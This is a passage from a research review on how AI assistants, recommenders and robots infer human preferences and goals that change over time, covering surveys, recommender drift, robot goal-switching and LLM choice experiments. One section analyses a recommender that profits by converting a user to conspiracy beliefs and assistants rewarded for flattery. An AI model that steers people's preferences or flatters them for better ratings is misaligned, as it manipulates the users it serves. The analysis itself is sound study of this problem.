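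Keswani and colleagues regard this as a basic limit of learning preferences from choices, and they recommend asking people for their reasons. But the reasons people give may not match their choices. Participants who completed all five sessions rated each feature's importance at the end, and those with stable answers reported using more features than their choices reflected. The study also covered only a period of days, and its participants were members of the public deciding hypothetical cases.

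### Ratings before and after life events

Li and colleagues surveyed 160 people over 13 weeks to decide how often the preferences of simulated users in HorizonBench should change. The participants completed seven surveys about two weeks apart and produced 83,024 ratings. In every survey they rated the same 52 everyday preferences, such as spicy food and competitive environments, on a seven-point scale. They also described a new experience they had planned for the next two weeks, chose six of their preferences that it might affect, and rated those. At the next survey they reported whether the event had happened and rated the six preferences again.

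An event counted as changing preferences if two to five of the six ratings moved by at least three points. Of the 470 events that had happened or were under way and had complete ratings, 17.5% met this definition, with a 95% confidence interval of 13.2% to 21.9%. The upper limit of five matches the way the benchmark's software changes its simulated users, and it leaves out any event after which all six ratings moved. The estimate depends heavily on what counts as a move:

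| Smallest move that counts | Share of events that changed preferences |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 69.6% |
| 2 points | 45.7% |
| 3 points | 17.5% |
| 4 points | 6.6% |

The rate for a single preference is lower than the rate for events. Events that met the three-point definition had an average of 2.61 large moves, so these moves account for about 8% of all the ratings that participants repeated. For an assistant that observes one informative choice a day, 8% in two weeks corresponds to a hazard rate of roughly 0.005, a tenth of the rate in the mug example. Even this rate may be too high for preferences in general, because participants picked the six preferences they expected the event to affect.

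It is also unclear how many ratings would have moved anyway. Li and colleagues do not report a comparable figure for periods when the planned event did not take place, or estimate how much a rating varies when someone simply repeats it. If each rating independently had a 5% chance of moving three points through noise alone, about 3% of events would meet the definition by accident. At 13%, about 18% would, which would account for the whole observed effect.

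If large moves were purely independent noise, with a 13% chance per rating, the events that met the definition would average 2.2 of them. Li and colleagues found an average of 2.61, so large moves tended to occur together. Events that really alter several preferences would produce this pattern, but so would a minority of participants who rate carelessly.

The released data could help settle the matter. They include the 52 recurring ratings from every survey, ratings around events that participants delayed or cancelled (which the 17.5% estimate leaves out), and participants' forecasts of their own future ratings. Economists have found that people underestimate how much their tastes will change, so someone who tells an assistant what she will want next month may herself be relying on a static prior.

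The figures are hard to generalize because nearly all the participants were under 40 and 87% worked in data annotation or AI training. The events were also planned, so the estimate provides little evidence about a sudden illness or the loss of a job.

### Longer records of behaviour

Neither dataset lasts long enough to capture slow change, most of which a survey of a few months would miss. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) reviews evidence that personality shifts towards greater self-control across adulthood, and that people reorder their priorities as their roles and time horizons change. Societies also change as younger generations replace older ones.

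Recommender systems hold records that span years, and researchers have modelled drift in them since at least 2009, when Yehuda Koren published *Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics*. A recent example is *Efficient Dataset Selection for Continual Adaptation of Generative Recommenders* (2026), which uses the listening histories of about 10,000 users of a music and podcast service from 2015 to 2025. The researchers trained a model on data up to the start of 2022 and compared ways of updating it every six months. Without updates, the model predicted listening less accurately over time. Adding a random fifth of the new data at each update recovered 38% of the lost accuracy after one year and 42% after three, measured against full retraining. Adding a fifth chosen to be varied and to resemble the latest month's listening recovered 72% and 78%.

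These losses reflect both real changes in taste and other causes, among which the researchers list new releases, seasons and changes of setting, such as commuting. For example, a model from 2022 cannot predict that someone will play a song released in 2024, even if their taste hasn't changed.

*ELBO_TDS* (2025) found more stability in a large commercial recommender. The data fluctuated from day to day, but for most users and items the fluctuations stayed within bounds and did not build up much over time. The two findings are compatible because the second covers a limited period and concerns the features the recommender receives. Those features can keep the same overall distribution while individual users change in opposite directions.

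Individuals also differ in how their preferences drift. *MEMOIR* (2026) scores each customer in a set of Amazon reviews on how much the categories they bought from changed between periods, how much their average rating varied, and how many of their items were new. Its own recommender, which assumes that a user's interests keep moving in a consistent direction, ranked items better than a strong competitor only for users with high or low drift. For the half of users in the middle, the competitor did better on every measure. The paper suggests, but did not test, that these users' interests move back and forth. Purchases are also an awkward measure of preference, since someone who buys a kettle and then a tent probably hasn't lost interest in kettles and just doesn't need another one.

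### Changes that the system causes

A system designed to serve people may also change their preferences. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) studied this in collaboration with OpenAI in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*. They randomly assigned participants to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or whatever they liked with ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Before and after the 28 days, participants said whether they would choose an AI to talk to about personal issues, and whether they would choose a human.

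Across all 981 participants in the analysis, the share who would choose an AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, and the share who would choose a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. Among those who had talked about personal topics, the share choosing an AI rose from 31.6% to 43.2%, and the share choosing a human fell from 82.6% to 72.3%. Among those who had talked about non-personal topics, neither share changed by more than 1.5 percentage points.

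Time alone cannot explain this difference, because all the groups took part for the same 28 days. But everyone used ChatGPT daily, so the study compares topics of conversation and has no group without ChatGPT. It also measured what people said they would choose, not whom they later turned to. Fewer than half of the 2,539 people who enrolled remained in the analysis.

Two shorter experiments by Shi and colleagues suggest how the change comes about. Participants had a single five-minute text conversation about an emotional experience, with either an AI or a human stranger. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. The effect appeared regardless of which partner people had originally wanted. Those who talked to the AI also came to think that AI offers more emotional support than they had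 believed. Part of the shift may therefore be learning, because people may want support as much as before but have new evidence about where to find it. A record of their choices would not show whether the system had informed them or changed what they value.

### Which preference a model should serve

Even if a model correctly detected every change in a person's preferences, its designer would still have to choose whether it should serve the earlier preference, the later one, or the one the person would endorse on reflection. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible standards for making this choice and find a serious weakness in each.

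The most familiar answer is to serve what the person wants at each moment, but this goes wrong when the system can influence those wants. Carroll and colleagues imagine Bob, who does not want to see conspiracy theories but would come to believe them if a recommender showed him some. The first such recommendation scores −100 by his original standards, and each later one scores +100 by his new standards. A system that maximizes the total of these scores therefore does best by converting him if it plans more than two steps ahead.

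A more general proof covers a person who has two possible states of mind and cannot return from the second to the first. If the system can satisfy the changed person better on average than it could ever satisfy the unchanged one, the best policy over a long enough planning horizon always includes causing the change. A system that plans only one step ahead avoids some of these incentives but gains others. For example, it has an incentive to show clickbait, which gets clicks immediately and loses users' trust later.

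Judging the system by the person's earlier preference means it gains nothing directly by altering that preference, but this standard also fixes whatever the person wanted when the developers measured it. If Bob already believed in conspiracy theories at that point, the system will keep showing them to him and try to win him back if he loses interest. Carroll and colleagues also adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a character named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even though it would not make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition will encourage him to become a poet, and he will dislike the life that follows.

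Keswani and colleagues argue that whether a model should follow a changed preference depends on why it changed. The model should follow the change if the participant's moral reasoning has developed, and disregard it if the participant was tired. Methods that favour recent data, such as NS-DPO, suit the first case, and methods that tolerate noisy answers suit the second. This approach comes close to serving the participant's considered preference, but it requires knowing the reasons for changes, which their own data don't include.

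One way to gather such information is to ask people again later. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) describes a browser-based system that detects consequential conversations with a language model and asks the user to judge the response immediately and again after events have unfolded. In a two-week trial with eight people, immediate and delayed judgements differed. This is enough to show that the method works, but not to estimate how often people revise their views.

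A later judgement is not always a more considered one. *Constructive Alignment* notes that people often plan to wait for a larger reward while both options are far off, then take the smaller one when it is within reach. In this case, the earlier preference is arguably the more considered one. Carroll and colleagues add that a system can also influence the later judgement. If only the person's final view counts, any successful manipulation is acceptable. They see a version of this problem in the usual training of chat assistants, where people rate responses after reading them and a flattering response may earn a better rating. Deciding in advance which preference is correct avoids this problem only if someone can justify the choice.

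The remaining standards are based on what would happen without the system. Under one, the system should serve the preferences that the person would have developed if it had done nothing. The participants in Shi and colleagues' study who discussed non-personal topics show roughly how those preferences would develop in a group, but nobody can observe this for an individual. This standard also doesn't count it as a benefit when a tutor or therapist helps someone develop in a better direction. Under a stricter standard, the system should serve current preferences without influencing them at all, which often leaves it with nothing useful to do.

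The last of the eight criteria permits a policy only if every version of the person who could result would rate it at least as highly as inaction. This protects both the believing and the unbelieving Bob, but inaction is the only policy that passes in his case.

Better data would not remove the disagreement, because Carroll and colleagues already assume that the system knows exactly what each version of the person wants and how one version turns into another. Bob's scores can't resolve it either, because they would be the same if the recommender were introducing him to classical music, which he disliked at first and then loved, and many people would welcome that influence. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* cites a recent proposal by Kanwal and Tran to define alignment as regulating how AI systems affect the development of human preferences.

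People can also have preferences about how their own preferences change, which the framework of Carroll and colleagues can express only indirectly. Alice stated such a preference when she told her assistant to refuse her later requests for unhealthy food. A model that stores only "prefers healthy food" leaves out what she wanted the assistant to do when she asks for a burger.

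## Robot experiments with goals that change mid-task

In a robot experiment, researchers can choose when a person's goal changes, so they know exactly when the robot's estimate becomes outdated. This is rarely possible with surveys or purchase records. The changes happen within minutes and concern the immediate task, such as which dish to cook, more than a lasting preference. The resulting error is the same as when a lasting preference changes, because a robot that misses the change keeps helping with the old goal.

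### A cook who changes recipe

In *I've Changed My Mind*, Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025) studied a robot that helps someone prepare one of 30 recipes without knowing which. The person and the robot take turns doing steps, such as fetching an ingredient or turning on the blender, and neither can repeat a step. The robot has a list of the recipes and, for each one, many of the orders in which a cook might do the steps.

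The robot keeps up to three candidate sequences, each a subset of the person's past actions that may still serve the current goal. It adds every new action to all of them, then checks each sequence for a recipe that could account for all its actions. The robot infers that the goal has changed if no sequence fits, and otherwise assumes that it hasn't.

Suppose a cook who planned a smoothie has fetched berries and yogurt and turned on the blender, and then fetches oats. If no recipe uses all four actions, the robot infers that the cook has switched recipes. To find which past actions still matter, it ranks them by generality, or how common they are across the recipes, and drops the least general ones until the rest fit a single recipe together with the newest action. Here it drops the blender action first, because few recipes need a blender, and the remaining berries, yogurt and oats fit a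 parfait.

The remaining actions matter because the cook will not repeat them. A cook who switches to a parfait with yogurt already on the counter has no reason to fetch it again, and a robot with no record of the first trip might count the lack of a second trip as evidence against a parfait. A hazard rate alone weakens the evidence from both the yogurt and the blender, when only the blender evidence is outdated.

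The robot also acts in ways that make the person's goal clearer. It favours steps shared by many of the recipes still under consideration, such as fetching a common ingredient. These steps are likely to be useful whichever recipe the person is making, and they leave the person with steps that are more distinctive of a particular recipe.

Ghose and colleagues tested the method on simulated cooks, using all 870 ordered pairs of a first and a second recipe. One type of cook never changed recipe. Another switched once at a random point, and a third switched once and had a 10% chance of making a mistake at each step. The main competitor was a recursive Bayesian filter with a hazard rate. Two other methods assumed a fixed goal but chose actions that would help reveal it.

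When the cook kept to one recipe, the new method and the filter both made their last wrong guess about halfway through the task. When the cook switched, the new method identified the second recipe sooner than the filter and was right more often overall. The fixed-goal methods did poorly after a switch, so choosing informative actions is not enough alone. The selective memory's contribution is less clear, because the filter lacks both the memory and the informative actions.

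The results also don't count false updates. These could be common with the third type of cook, because a mistaken action can rule out every candidate sequence, as a switch does. The average task took 28.7 steps when the cook made no mistakes, about 14 of them by the cook, so roughly three-quarters of these runs would contain at least one mistake. The new method still did better than the filter with this cook, but a user might mind if the robot helped with a dish she never considered.

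The robot estimates which recipe a sequence of actions belongs to using a classifier that Ghose and colleagues trained on 300,000 simulated sequences. The classifier was right on 86.8% of held-out sequences, but each of these came from a single recipe, so the figure doesn't measure how well the robot handles switches. The classifier has learned what cooks do when they keep the same goal, and it depends on the rest of the system to remove actions that belong to the old goal.

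The only participant in the physical robot test was one of the researchers, who began a berry smoothie and then switched to a fruit parfait by putting yogurt in a glass instead of the blender. The robot detected the switch and fetched oatmeal. With the Bayesian filter, it had trouble recognising the parfait until the final step. The test shows that the method can run on a real robot, but a single planned switch by someone who knows the system is very weak evidence about other users.

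*Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025), a second paper from the same group, let a robot ask a question when its uncertainty was high enough to justify interrupting. In simulations with no fixed list of recipes, about two questions per task raised the share of correct guesses from 57.5% to 75.2%. But the simulated cooks never changed their goal, and the paper leaves changing goals to future work. A robot that asks only when it is uncertain may fail to ask after a switch, because a strong outdated prior makes it confident.

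### Destinations that change without notice

*Trajectory Prediction via Bayesian Intention Inference under Unknown Goals and Kinematics* tests a similar problem with a simulated target that heads for one of 45 possible destinations on a map with obstacles and sometimes switches to another. The full method treats the goal as a Markov process, in which the goal can change at any step and the next goal depends only on the current one. It also estimates how closely the target keeps to the shortest path, which β represented in the formula for goal inference.

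In one example, the target headed for three destinations in turn. All the methods identified the first. Those that assumed a fixed goal did not respond to the first switch, and after the second they favoured a destination that the target was moving away from. The methods that allowed switching identified both new destinations.

A larger test used 500 random paths on which the goal changed every 30 to 100 steps. It compared all four combinations of the two assumptions:

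| Goal | Adherence to the shortest path | Average probability given to the true goal | Accuracy in predicting the target's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Preset | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| Fixed | Estimated | 0.16 | 0.34 |
| Can change | Preset | 0.31 | 0.55 |
| Can change | Estimated | 0.34 | 0.61 |

Allowing the goal to change nearly doubled the average probability given to the true goal, to 0.34. An even spread over the 45 destinations would give each 0.02. The steps just after each switch lower the average because there is little evidence of the new goal yet.

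The table also shows the difference between a prior about how people act, such as "people usually take short routes", and a prior about what they want, such as "this person is going to the door". Learning how direct the target's movements were did not help a method that wrongly assumed the target's goal was fixed. The method treated the target's turns as erratic movement, as the fixed-goal model did in the maze experiments by Baker and colleagues.

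A wrong prior about how people act can also cause false updates. In another example, the target wandered more than the preset value allowed for. The method that could change its goal estimate but not this value mistook stray movements for signs of a new goal, so its estimate swung between destinations from one step to the next. The full method learned that the target was erratic, and its estimate stayed steadier.

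The targets in all these tests were simulated. In eight further trials, a drone or a four-legged robot headed for a goal that an operator moved by hand, and the method followed the changes. The paper also tested the method on recordings of real pedestrians, where its average error was 0.34 to 0.46 metres, depending on the scene. That comparison did not separate out pedestrians who changed destination, so it measures general accuracy rather than adaptation.

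An earlier method, from *Inferring Non-Stationary Human Preferences for Human-Agent Teams* (Hughes, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020), limits how much of the past the robot uses by estimating preferences from short windows of observations. It uses inverse reinforcement learning, which estimates the rewards that would make someone's behaviour sensible. Each new estimate updates the robot's belief about the person's preferences, and a large difference between successive beliefs signals a change of intent. In simulations, the method tracked changing preferences and helped a robot improve its team's performance.

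Short windows, like discounting, leave each estimate with little data. When preferences drift gradually, the robot's belief may follow them closely, yet successive beliefs may be so similar that the robot never detects a change. This is harmless if the robot only needs the current preference, but not if it waits until it detects a change to ask the person or discard old notes.

### When a fixed assumption helps

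Some fixed assumptions about people can make a model more robust to change. In *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI*, Swamy, Schulz and colleagues (2019) compared two ways for a self-driving car to predict a human driver. A structured model assumed that the driver pursues a weighted mix of aims, such as making progress, staying in lane and avoiding other cars, and learned the weights from the driver's behaviour. A black-box neural network learned to predict the driver's actions without assuming any aims.

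In the test, two trucks blocked two of three lanes, and the robot car did best by merging into the free lane ahead of the human driver, who would slow down to make room. The structured model led the robot to merge even when its training data contained only people driving alone, because it had a built-in assumption that drivers avoid collisions. The black-box model performed similarly well only after training on data from ideal merges, and it needed about ten times as much data.

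Swamy and colleagues then altered the simulated driver without retraining either model. Some of the new drivers had blind spots, planned only one step ahead or braked in a panic. An aggressive one tried to stay in front of the robot. The structured model generally transferred better, including to the aggressive driver and the one with blind spots. Both models performed as well as before with two drivers who behaved much like the original.

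Part of this advantage came from wrong predictions. The structured model expected the aggressive driver to slow down more than he did, so the robot merged in front of him. With an accurate prediction, the robot would have rejected the merge, because its planner looked only a short way ahead and the benefit came later. The error happened to compensate for the planner's short horizon, but in a different task it might have made the robot perform worse. Swamy and colleagues expect black-box models to do better on average once they have enough data from the right situations.

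The experiment supports keeping a prior about how people act, namely that they pursue aims and react to other cars, much more strongly than it supports keeping a prior about what a particular person wants. The weights came from the original driver and were plainly wrong for the aggressive one. No driver changed during a drive, so the experiment did not test whether either model could detect a change and recover. The scores also measured the robot's reward, so cutting in front of a driver who wants to stay ahead counts as a success, even though it would be a failure for a model meant to serve that driver.

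In *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* (2021), Knott, Carroll and colleagues found a similar advantage for structure in Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. They wrote tests for unusual situations, such as a partner who stands still or insists on delivering a soup. A planner built around explicit tasks passed 95% of the tests that required adjusting to a partner's behaviour without using memory. No agent trained by deep reinforcement learning, which learns by trial and error, scored above 65% on the full set of tests.

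The planner also passed 75% of the tests designed to require memory of the partner's behaviour, although it had almost no memory. In some of these tests, the agent should take over the cooking when its partner is idle, and an agent that always does the next useful job will pass without inferring anything about its partner. A good general strategy can therefore make up for a poor model of a person's intent when the task has one shared aim, but it would help less when a robot has to choose between making a smoothie and a parfait.

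### What simulated people can and cannot show

With simulated people, researchers can repeat the same change many times and vary one assumption at a time. *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025) did this in a version of Overcooked by replacing the agent's partner halfway through a game with one that played differently. The full agent could shift its belief between partner types. A version without this ability became so confident in the first type that it never recovered after the switch, and its score fell in the second half. Both versions weighed evidence by the same rule, so the comparison indicates that the static prior caused the failure.

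*CooT* (2025) used a similar switch to measure recovery lag. Its agent adapts by reading a record of recent games, without changing its trained weights. After a switch between simulated partners with opposing habits, the agent took 3.67 games on average, and at most six, to reach the score expected with the new partner. Unlike these simulated partners, a human might give up or adjust to the agent before then.

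Simulations also cover rare events. Knott and colleagues first tried testing their agents with human players, but people differed so much that a clear result would have needed a very large sample. A small study may also include no unusual partners of the kind a widely used system will eventually encounter.

Simulations can't show how real people change their minds. The simulated cooks followed the same 30 recipes that the robot had on its list, so the list always included the cook's goal. The cooks were also equally likely to switch to any other recipe, whatever they had already prepared. In a real kitchen, someone with berries and yogurt on the counter might be more likely to switch to a parfait than to a stew. Keeping those past actions would then help the robot guess the new goal, but the switch would be harder to detect because the recipes share many steps. The robot's mistakes would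 also do less harm, since much of its help would suit either dish.

People may also hesitate, combine two goals or change their minds because of something the robot did. A programmed switch includes these behaviors only if researchers add them, and they would first need to observe how people behave. The 870 recipe pairs therefore cover possible switches well but don't show which ones are common.

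### Experiments with human participants

In several recent experiments, people's goals change because the task moves on. *Hierarchical Intention Tracking with Switching Trees for Real-Time Adaptation* (Huang, Mun and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that helps people assemble parts in whatever order they choose. The robot tracks both the current subtask and whether the person wants physical help, assuming a fixed probability that the person's intention stays the same from one interval to the next. If it detects signs that it has wrongly inferred a request for help, it returns to working independently. This limits the harm from a false update without making the robot slower to respond to every change. In a user study, participants rated the system above the alternatives for trust and adaptability.

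*Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (Fu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) addresses goals missing from the robot's list of possible goals. As a person steers a robot arm with a joystick, a language model repeatedly proposes new goals that suit the scene. Once the person has opened the oven, for example, putting food in it becomes a possible goal. If the person's movements match none of the proposed goals, the robot stops assisting and leaves the person in full control.

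The system also caps the probability of any goal at 0.95. In the earlier example with a mug and a book, this cap would let three steps towards the book reverse the estimate, however long the person had moved towards the mug. A cap is easy to add to an existing system, but it involves the same trade-off as a hazard rate.

Eleven of the 12 participants preferred the system to the alternatives, which included steering without help. Participants spent less time at the joystick than when steering alone, with similar success and completion times. Some complained that a competing system, which commits to one goal at a time, kept interrupting them with wrong guesses. Participants were not asked to abandon a goal halfway, so the study mainly shows the value of keeping up as a person moves to the next step of a task.

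Two other studies redirected people during a task. In *Probabilistic Human Intent Prediction for Mobile Manipulation*, Contreras, Chiou and colleagues (2025) recorded five people operating a simulated mobile robot on five tasks each. Their method gives earlier movements less weight over time and needs no list of goals. In the tasks with a redirection, its predictions were 39.5% more stable than those of competing methods when the operator was driving the robot and 31.4% more stable when the operator was using its arm. The researchers ran the predictions on recordings afterwards, so wrong predictions could not affect anyone's movements.

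In *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), twelve participants steered a robot arm towards one of three objects on a desk. In some trials, a sound played when the arm crossed an invisible line, and participants had to switch to another object. In others, they had to switch and then switch back. They worked without assistance, with standard assistance from the robot, or with a version that also let them feel, through the arm's resistance, which way the robot was guiding them.

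Standard assistance shortened the task but did not bring the robot's commands closer to the participant's. When participants switched back and forth between goals, the two sets of commands differed more than they did without assistance. An outdated prior may have contributed, because Chen and colleagues' goal-inference formula multiplies each goal's previous probability by the new evidence and has no term for a switch. They made the inference more responsive by comparing both the latest movement and the last six commands with each possible goal.

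The version with resistance inferred goals in the same way but reduced disagreement and shortened the task further. Participants could feel which object the robot was steering towards and correct it sooner. The lower disagreement might also mean that people gave in to the robot, but each trial ended only when they had grasped the object, so the guidance did not keep them from finishing. Making a robot's estimate noticeable can therefore reduce the problems an outdated prior causes, even when the estimate is no better.

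The sound also told participants exactly when to change goals, so they switched with unusually little hesitation. Someone who changes their mind without a cue may slow down or reach halfway towards one object before choosing another. A robot could use that hesitation as an early sign of change, or mistake it for noise and keep helping with the old goal.

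## Choice experiments with language models

The designers of the robots above wrote the rules that updated each robot's beliefs, so they could check whether those rules allowed for a change of goal. A language model has no such written rules, so researchers give it a series of choices and infer from its answers how it uses earlier evidence. In some experiments the model must learn what a person prefers, and in others it must earn rewards while the best option changes.

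### Recommending flights

In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), Qiu, Sha and colleagues had language models act as flight-booking assistants for simulated users. In each of five rounds, the assistant saw the departure time, duration, number of stops and price of three flights and recommended one. The user then revealed their favourite. After each round, the researchers tested the assistant on 100 new sets of three flights, without telling it the answers.

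Each user has a hidden weight of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1 for each of the four features. A weight of −1 on price means a strong preference for cheap flights. The user multiplies each feature's value by its weight, adds the results and picks the flight with the highest total. There are 5⁴ − 1 = 624 possible users, excluding the one whose weights are all 0.

With only 624 possible users, a program can do the Bayesian calculation exactly. The researchers' Bayesian Assistant starts by giving each user equal probability. After each choice, it rules out every user who would have picked a different flight and bases its next recommendation on the average weights of those who remain. It matched the user's choice 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five, compared with 33% for guessing.

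The eight language models that Qiu and colleagues tested scored between 37% and 58% after five rounds, and most had barely improved since the first. Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, stayed at 37% even after 30 rounds. When people took the assistant's role for a subset of 48 users, they improved from 39% to 47%.

Gemma had trouble using preferences as well as inferring them. When the researchers gave it the Bayesian Assistant's estimate of the user's preferences in words, it still recommended the right flight only 38% of the time. They also asked Gemma to rate each preference on a scale and calculated the best flight from its ratings. The calculated choice was right 48% of the time without the estimate and 62% with it.

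*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap with film ratings. The models saw 50 ratings from a user who belonged to one of four types, then predicted the user's rating of another film. Larger models identified the user's type more accurately, but this did not reliably improve their predictions. An assistant can therefore serve someone badly even when its estimate of what they want is up to date.

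### Default assumptions

*Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* (van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2026), a summary by two of the researchers, reports that untrained models often fall back on simple assumptions, such as that everyone wants the cheapest flight. Before any interaction, Gemini 1.5 Pro expected users to prefer cheap, short and early flights. Gemma mostly expected no preference, apart from a moderate one for fewer stops.

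These expectations are priors stored in trained weights, and they affected some users much more than others. Gemma's final accuracy fell by about ten percentage points for each unit of distance between a user's preference weights and Gemma's initial expectation, on a scale from 0 to about 2. The Bayesian Assistant's accuracy did not fall with this distance. In one example with an unusual user, Gemma kept giving high probability to preferences that the user's choices had already contradicted.

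The same defaults helped with real people's preferences. Qiu and colleagues asked 500 participants to state their preferences and then choose flights, and most wanted cheap ones. Gemma's accuracy on simulated users with these stated preferences was about 60%, instead of 37%. But it did not improve over the rounds, so it was relying on what people in general want. Such a model would look well personalised in a test with typical users, but would have little ability to follow someone whose tastes became less typical.

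More recent models learn more from choices. In *Can an LLM Learn Preferences from Choice Data?*, Kim, Kovach and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5, Gemini and Claude up to 125 choices by a simulated investor, who divided a budget between two assets, only one of which would pay out. Without seeing any choices, GPT-5 recommended whatever maximised the expected return. Recommendations generally improved as the models saw more choices, but GPT-5 learned ordinary risk aversion better than disappointment aversion (an extra weight on the worse outcome). Claude learned well across the widest range of preferences. The investor's preferences stayed fixed, so the experiment did not test how well the models adapt when preferences change.

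### Training on an ideal assistant's answers

Qiu and colleagues then trained three of the smaller models further, using ten five-round conversations for each of the 624 users. In one version of these conversations, the assistant always recommended the flight that the user would choose. In the other, it gave the Bayesian Assistant's recommendation, which was often wrong in the early rounds. The second version worked better for all three models:

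| Model | Accuracy before further training | After training on true choices | After training on the Bayesian Assistant's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38% | 62% | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 53% | 68% |

The models learned more from the Bayesian Assistant's answers, which were sometimes wrong, than from answers that were always correct. In the first round nobody can know what the user likes, so a correct recommendation is an example of an answer that the evidence doesn't support. The Bayesian Assistant gives the best guess from the evidence so far and changes it as evidence arrives. Random errors don't help in this way. Gemma reached only 45% accuracy when it was trained on true choices with 40% of them replaced by random wrong answers.

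The teacher's prior mattered less than how the teacher updated it. Gemma reached 76% accuracy with a teacher that started from equal probabilities, and 66% with one that started from the opposite of Gemma's own expectations. The training also improved Gemma's accuracy on other tasks, from 37% to 66% on hotel recommendations and from 54% to 73% on shopping with real products, although training directly on the shopping task gave 84%.

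All of this training taught the models to learn a fixed preference. The prompt states that the user's preferences "remain the same", and the prompt for a version of the flight task in *Value of Information* (2026) also describes them as fixed. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that real preferences may change over time.

The Bayesian Assistant would perform particularly badly after such a change, because it would already have permanently ruled out the user's new preference if that preference would have led to a different choice in even one earlier round. The trained version of Gemma outperformed the Bayesian Assistant when between 10% and 60% of a simulated user's choices were inconsistent with their preferences. That robustness might also help after a lasting change, but the experiment did not test this, because the inconsistent choices were scattered through the conversation.

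### When the order of evidence should matter

In *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) found that the version of Gemma trained on the Bayesian Assistant's answers agreed with that assistant 84% of the time in the fifth round, compared with 69% for the version trained on true choices. Shuffling the first four rounds did not significantly change either figure.

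In the mug example, a model should ignore the order of the steps only if the person's preference is fixed. Suppose someone takes two steps towards the mug and two towards the book. A model that assumes a fixed goal gives the mug a probability of 0.5 whichever pair comes first. A model with a hazard rate of 0.05 gives it 0.31 if the book steps come last and 0.69 if the mug steps do.

The shuffling result is also weaker evidence than it appears. Because the flights in each round were random, shuffling the rounds produces conversations of the same general kind. A model that used only the most recent choice would therefore get about the same average score before and after shuffling, even if many of its individual answers changed. The 84% agreement is more informative, because the Bayesian Assistant ignores order and a model that copies it closely must largely ignore it too.

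High agreement with the Bayesian Assistant could therefore even be a bad sign if users' preferences change, because a model that agreed with it perfectly would also make its mistakes. Choices made under an old preference would be weak evidence about the new one, but they would be consistent with each other, so the Bayesian Assistant would assign a high probability to the old preference. Tsvilodub and colleagues did not test changing preferences, but they did replace some of the user's choices with random ones. With one random choice, the Bayesian Assistant's match with the user's true preference fell from 81% to 68%, and with three it fell to 42%.

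### When the best option reverses

Other experiments change the reward for an action rather than a person's preference. Many use a bandit task, in which the model repeatedly chooses between options, called "arms," that pay out with unknown probabilities. In *S1CogBench*, Hou (2026) tested eight models over ten runs of a version in which the better of two arms switched three times per run.

One model, Minitaur, chose the same arm on all 800 trials. Three others adapted. In the first five trials after a reversal, Jev chose the new best arm 37% of the time, Intern-Decision 42% and Nox 55%. By trials 15 to 19, all three chose it more than 80% of the time. The models differ in what their developers trained them to do:

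| Model | Training | Choice of the new best arm in trials 15–19 after a reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Intern-Decision | Making a choice from listed options, starting from Qwen3.5-4B | 91% |
| Jev | Commercial model for choosing from listed options | 85% |
| Nox | Making a choice from listed options, starting from a Qwen3.5 base model | 83% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | General-purpose language model | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | General-purpose language model | 55% |
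| Laya | Making a choice from listed options, using a text encoder | 46% |
| CLM | Matching a description of the situation to the most similar option | 43% |
| Minitaur | Predicting what people chose in psychology experiments | Same arm throughout |

The comparison between Intern-Decision and Qwen3.5-4B is the most useful, because Intern-Decision is Qwen3.5-4B with further training. The 36-point difference suggests that training can greatly improve adaptation without changing the architecture, although ten runs is a small sample. Laya and CLM were also trained for decisions, so that training isn't enough by itself.

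The probability Minitaur gave to its favourite arm varied between 0.56 and 0.93. Hou's procedure always selected the more probable arm, so the choice was the same every time and did not reveal this variation. A tester who looked only at the probabilities might have mistaken the variation for adaptation.

Its training may explain why it got stuck. People in such experiments often repeat their last choice, so a model can do fairly well by predicting repetition. This works when the model is given a real person's choices, because the person eventually switches and the model's predictions follow. When the model acts on its own predictions, it has no human switch to follow and can keep repeating the same choice. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) illustrates the problem with a simple repetition model, which predicts human choices reasonably well in a task with one reversal. The paper also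 tested Centaur, a model built for the same purpose as Minitaur, and found that its response to the reversal was weak and variable, and absent in some runs.

This distinction affects how developers should test a human-intent model. A model that predicts a user's next choice from their real history may look accurate because the user adapts and the history records the change. If the model instead chooses on the user's behalf, the history fills with its own earlier choices, and it may keep repeating them.

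A model can adapt well in one reversal task and poorly in another. Hou also used a card-sorting test, in which the correct rule for matching cards changes without warning. People were right on 50% of trials and the seven open models on 25% to 32%, while guessing would give 25%. On 33% of trials, Nox, which had adapted well in the bandit task, repeated a rule that had just proved wrong, compared with 7% for people. Claude models that reasoned before answering were right about 65% of the time on a small set of 74 decisions, so the written version of the test can be learned from feedback.

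Switching involves deciding when to give up the old option and what to choose instead. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) separates these decisions with a game in which players fill nets with animals. The value of each kind of animal sometimes jumps, and a player who changes to another kind loses what is already in the net. People tend to persist too long. GPT-5 persisted even longer, but once it switched, it picked the best alternative as efficiently as people did. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so less efficiently than people. Persistence is partly reasonable in this game because switching loses progress, as it would for someone halfway through cooking a meal. Most questions to an assistant don't involve such a loss.

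### Switching after one error

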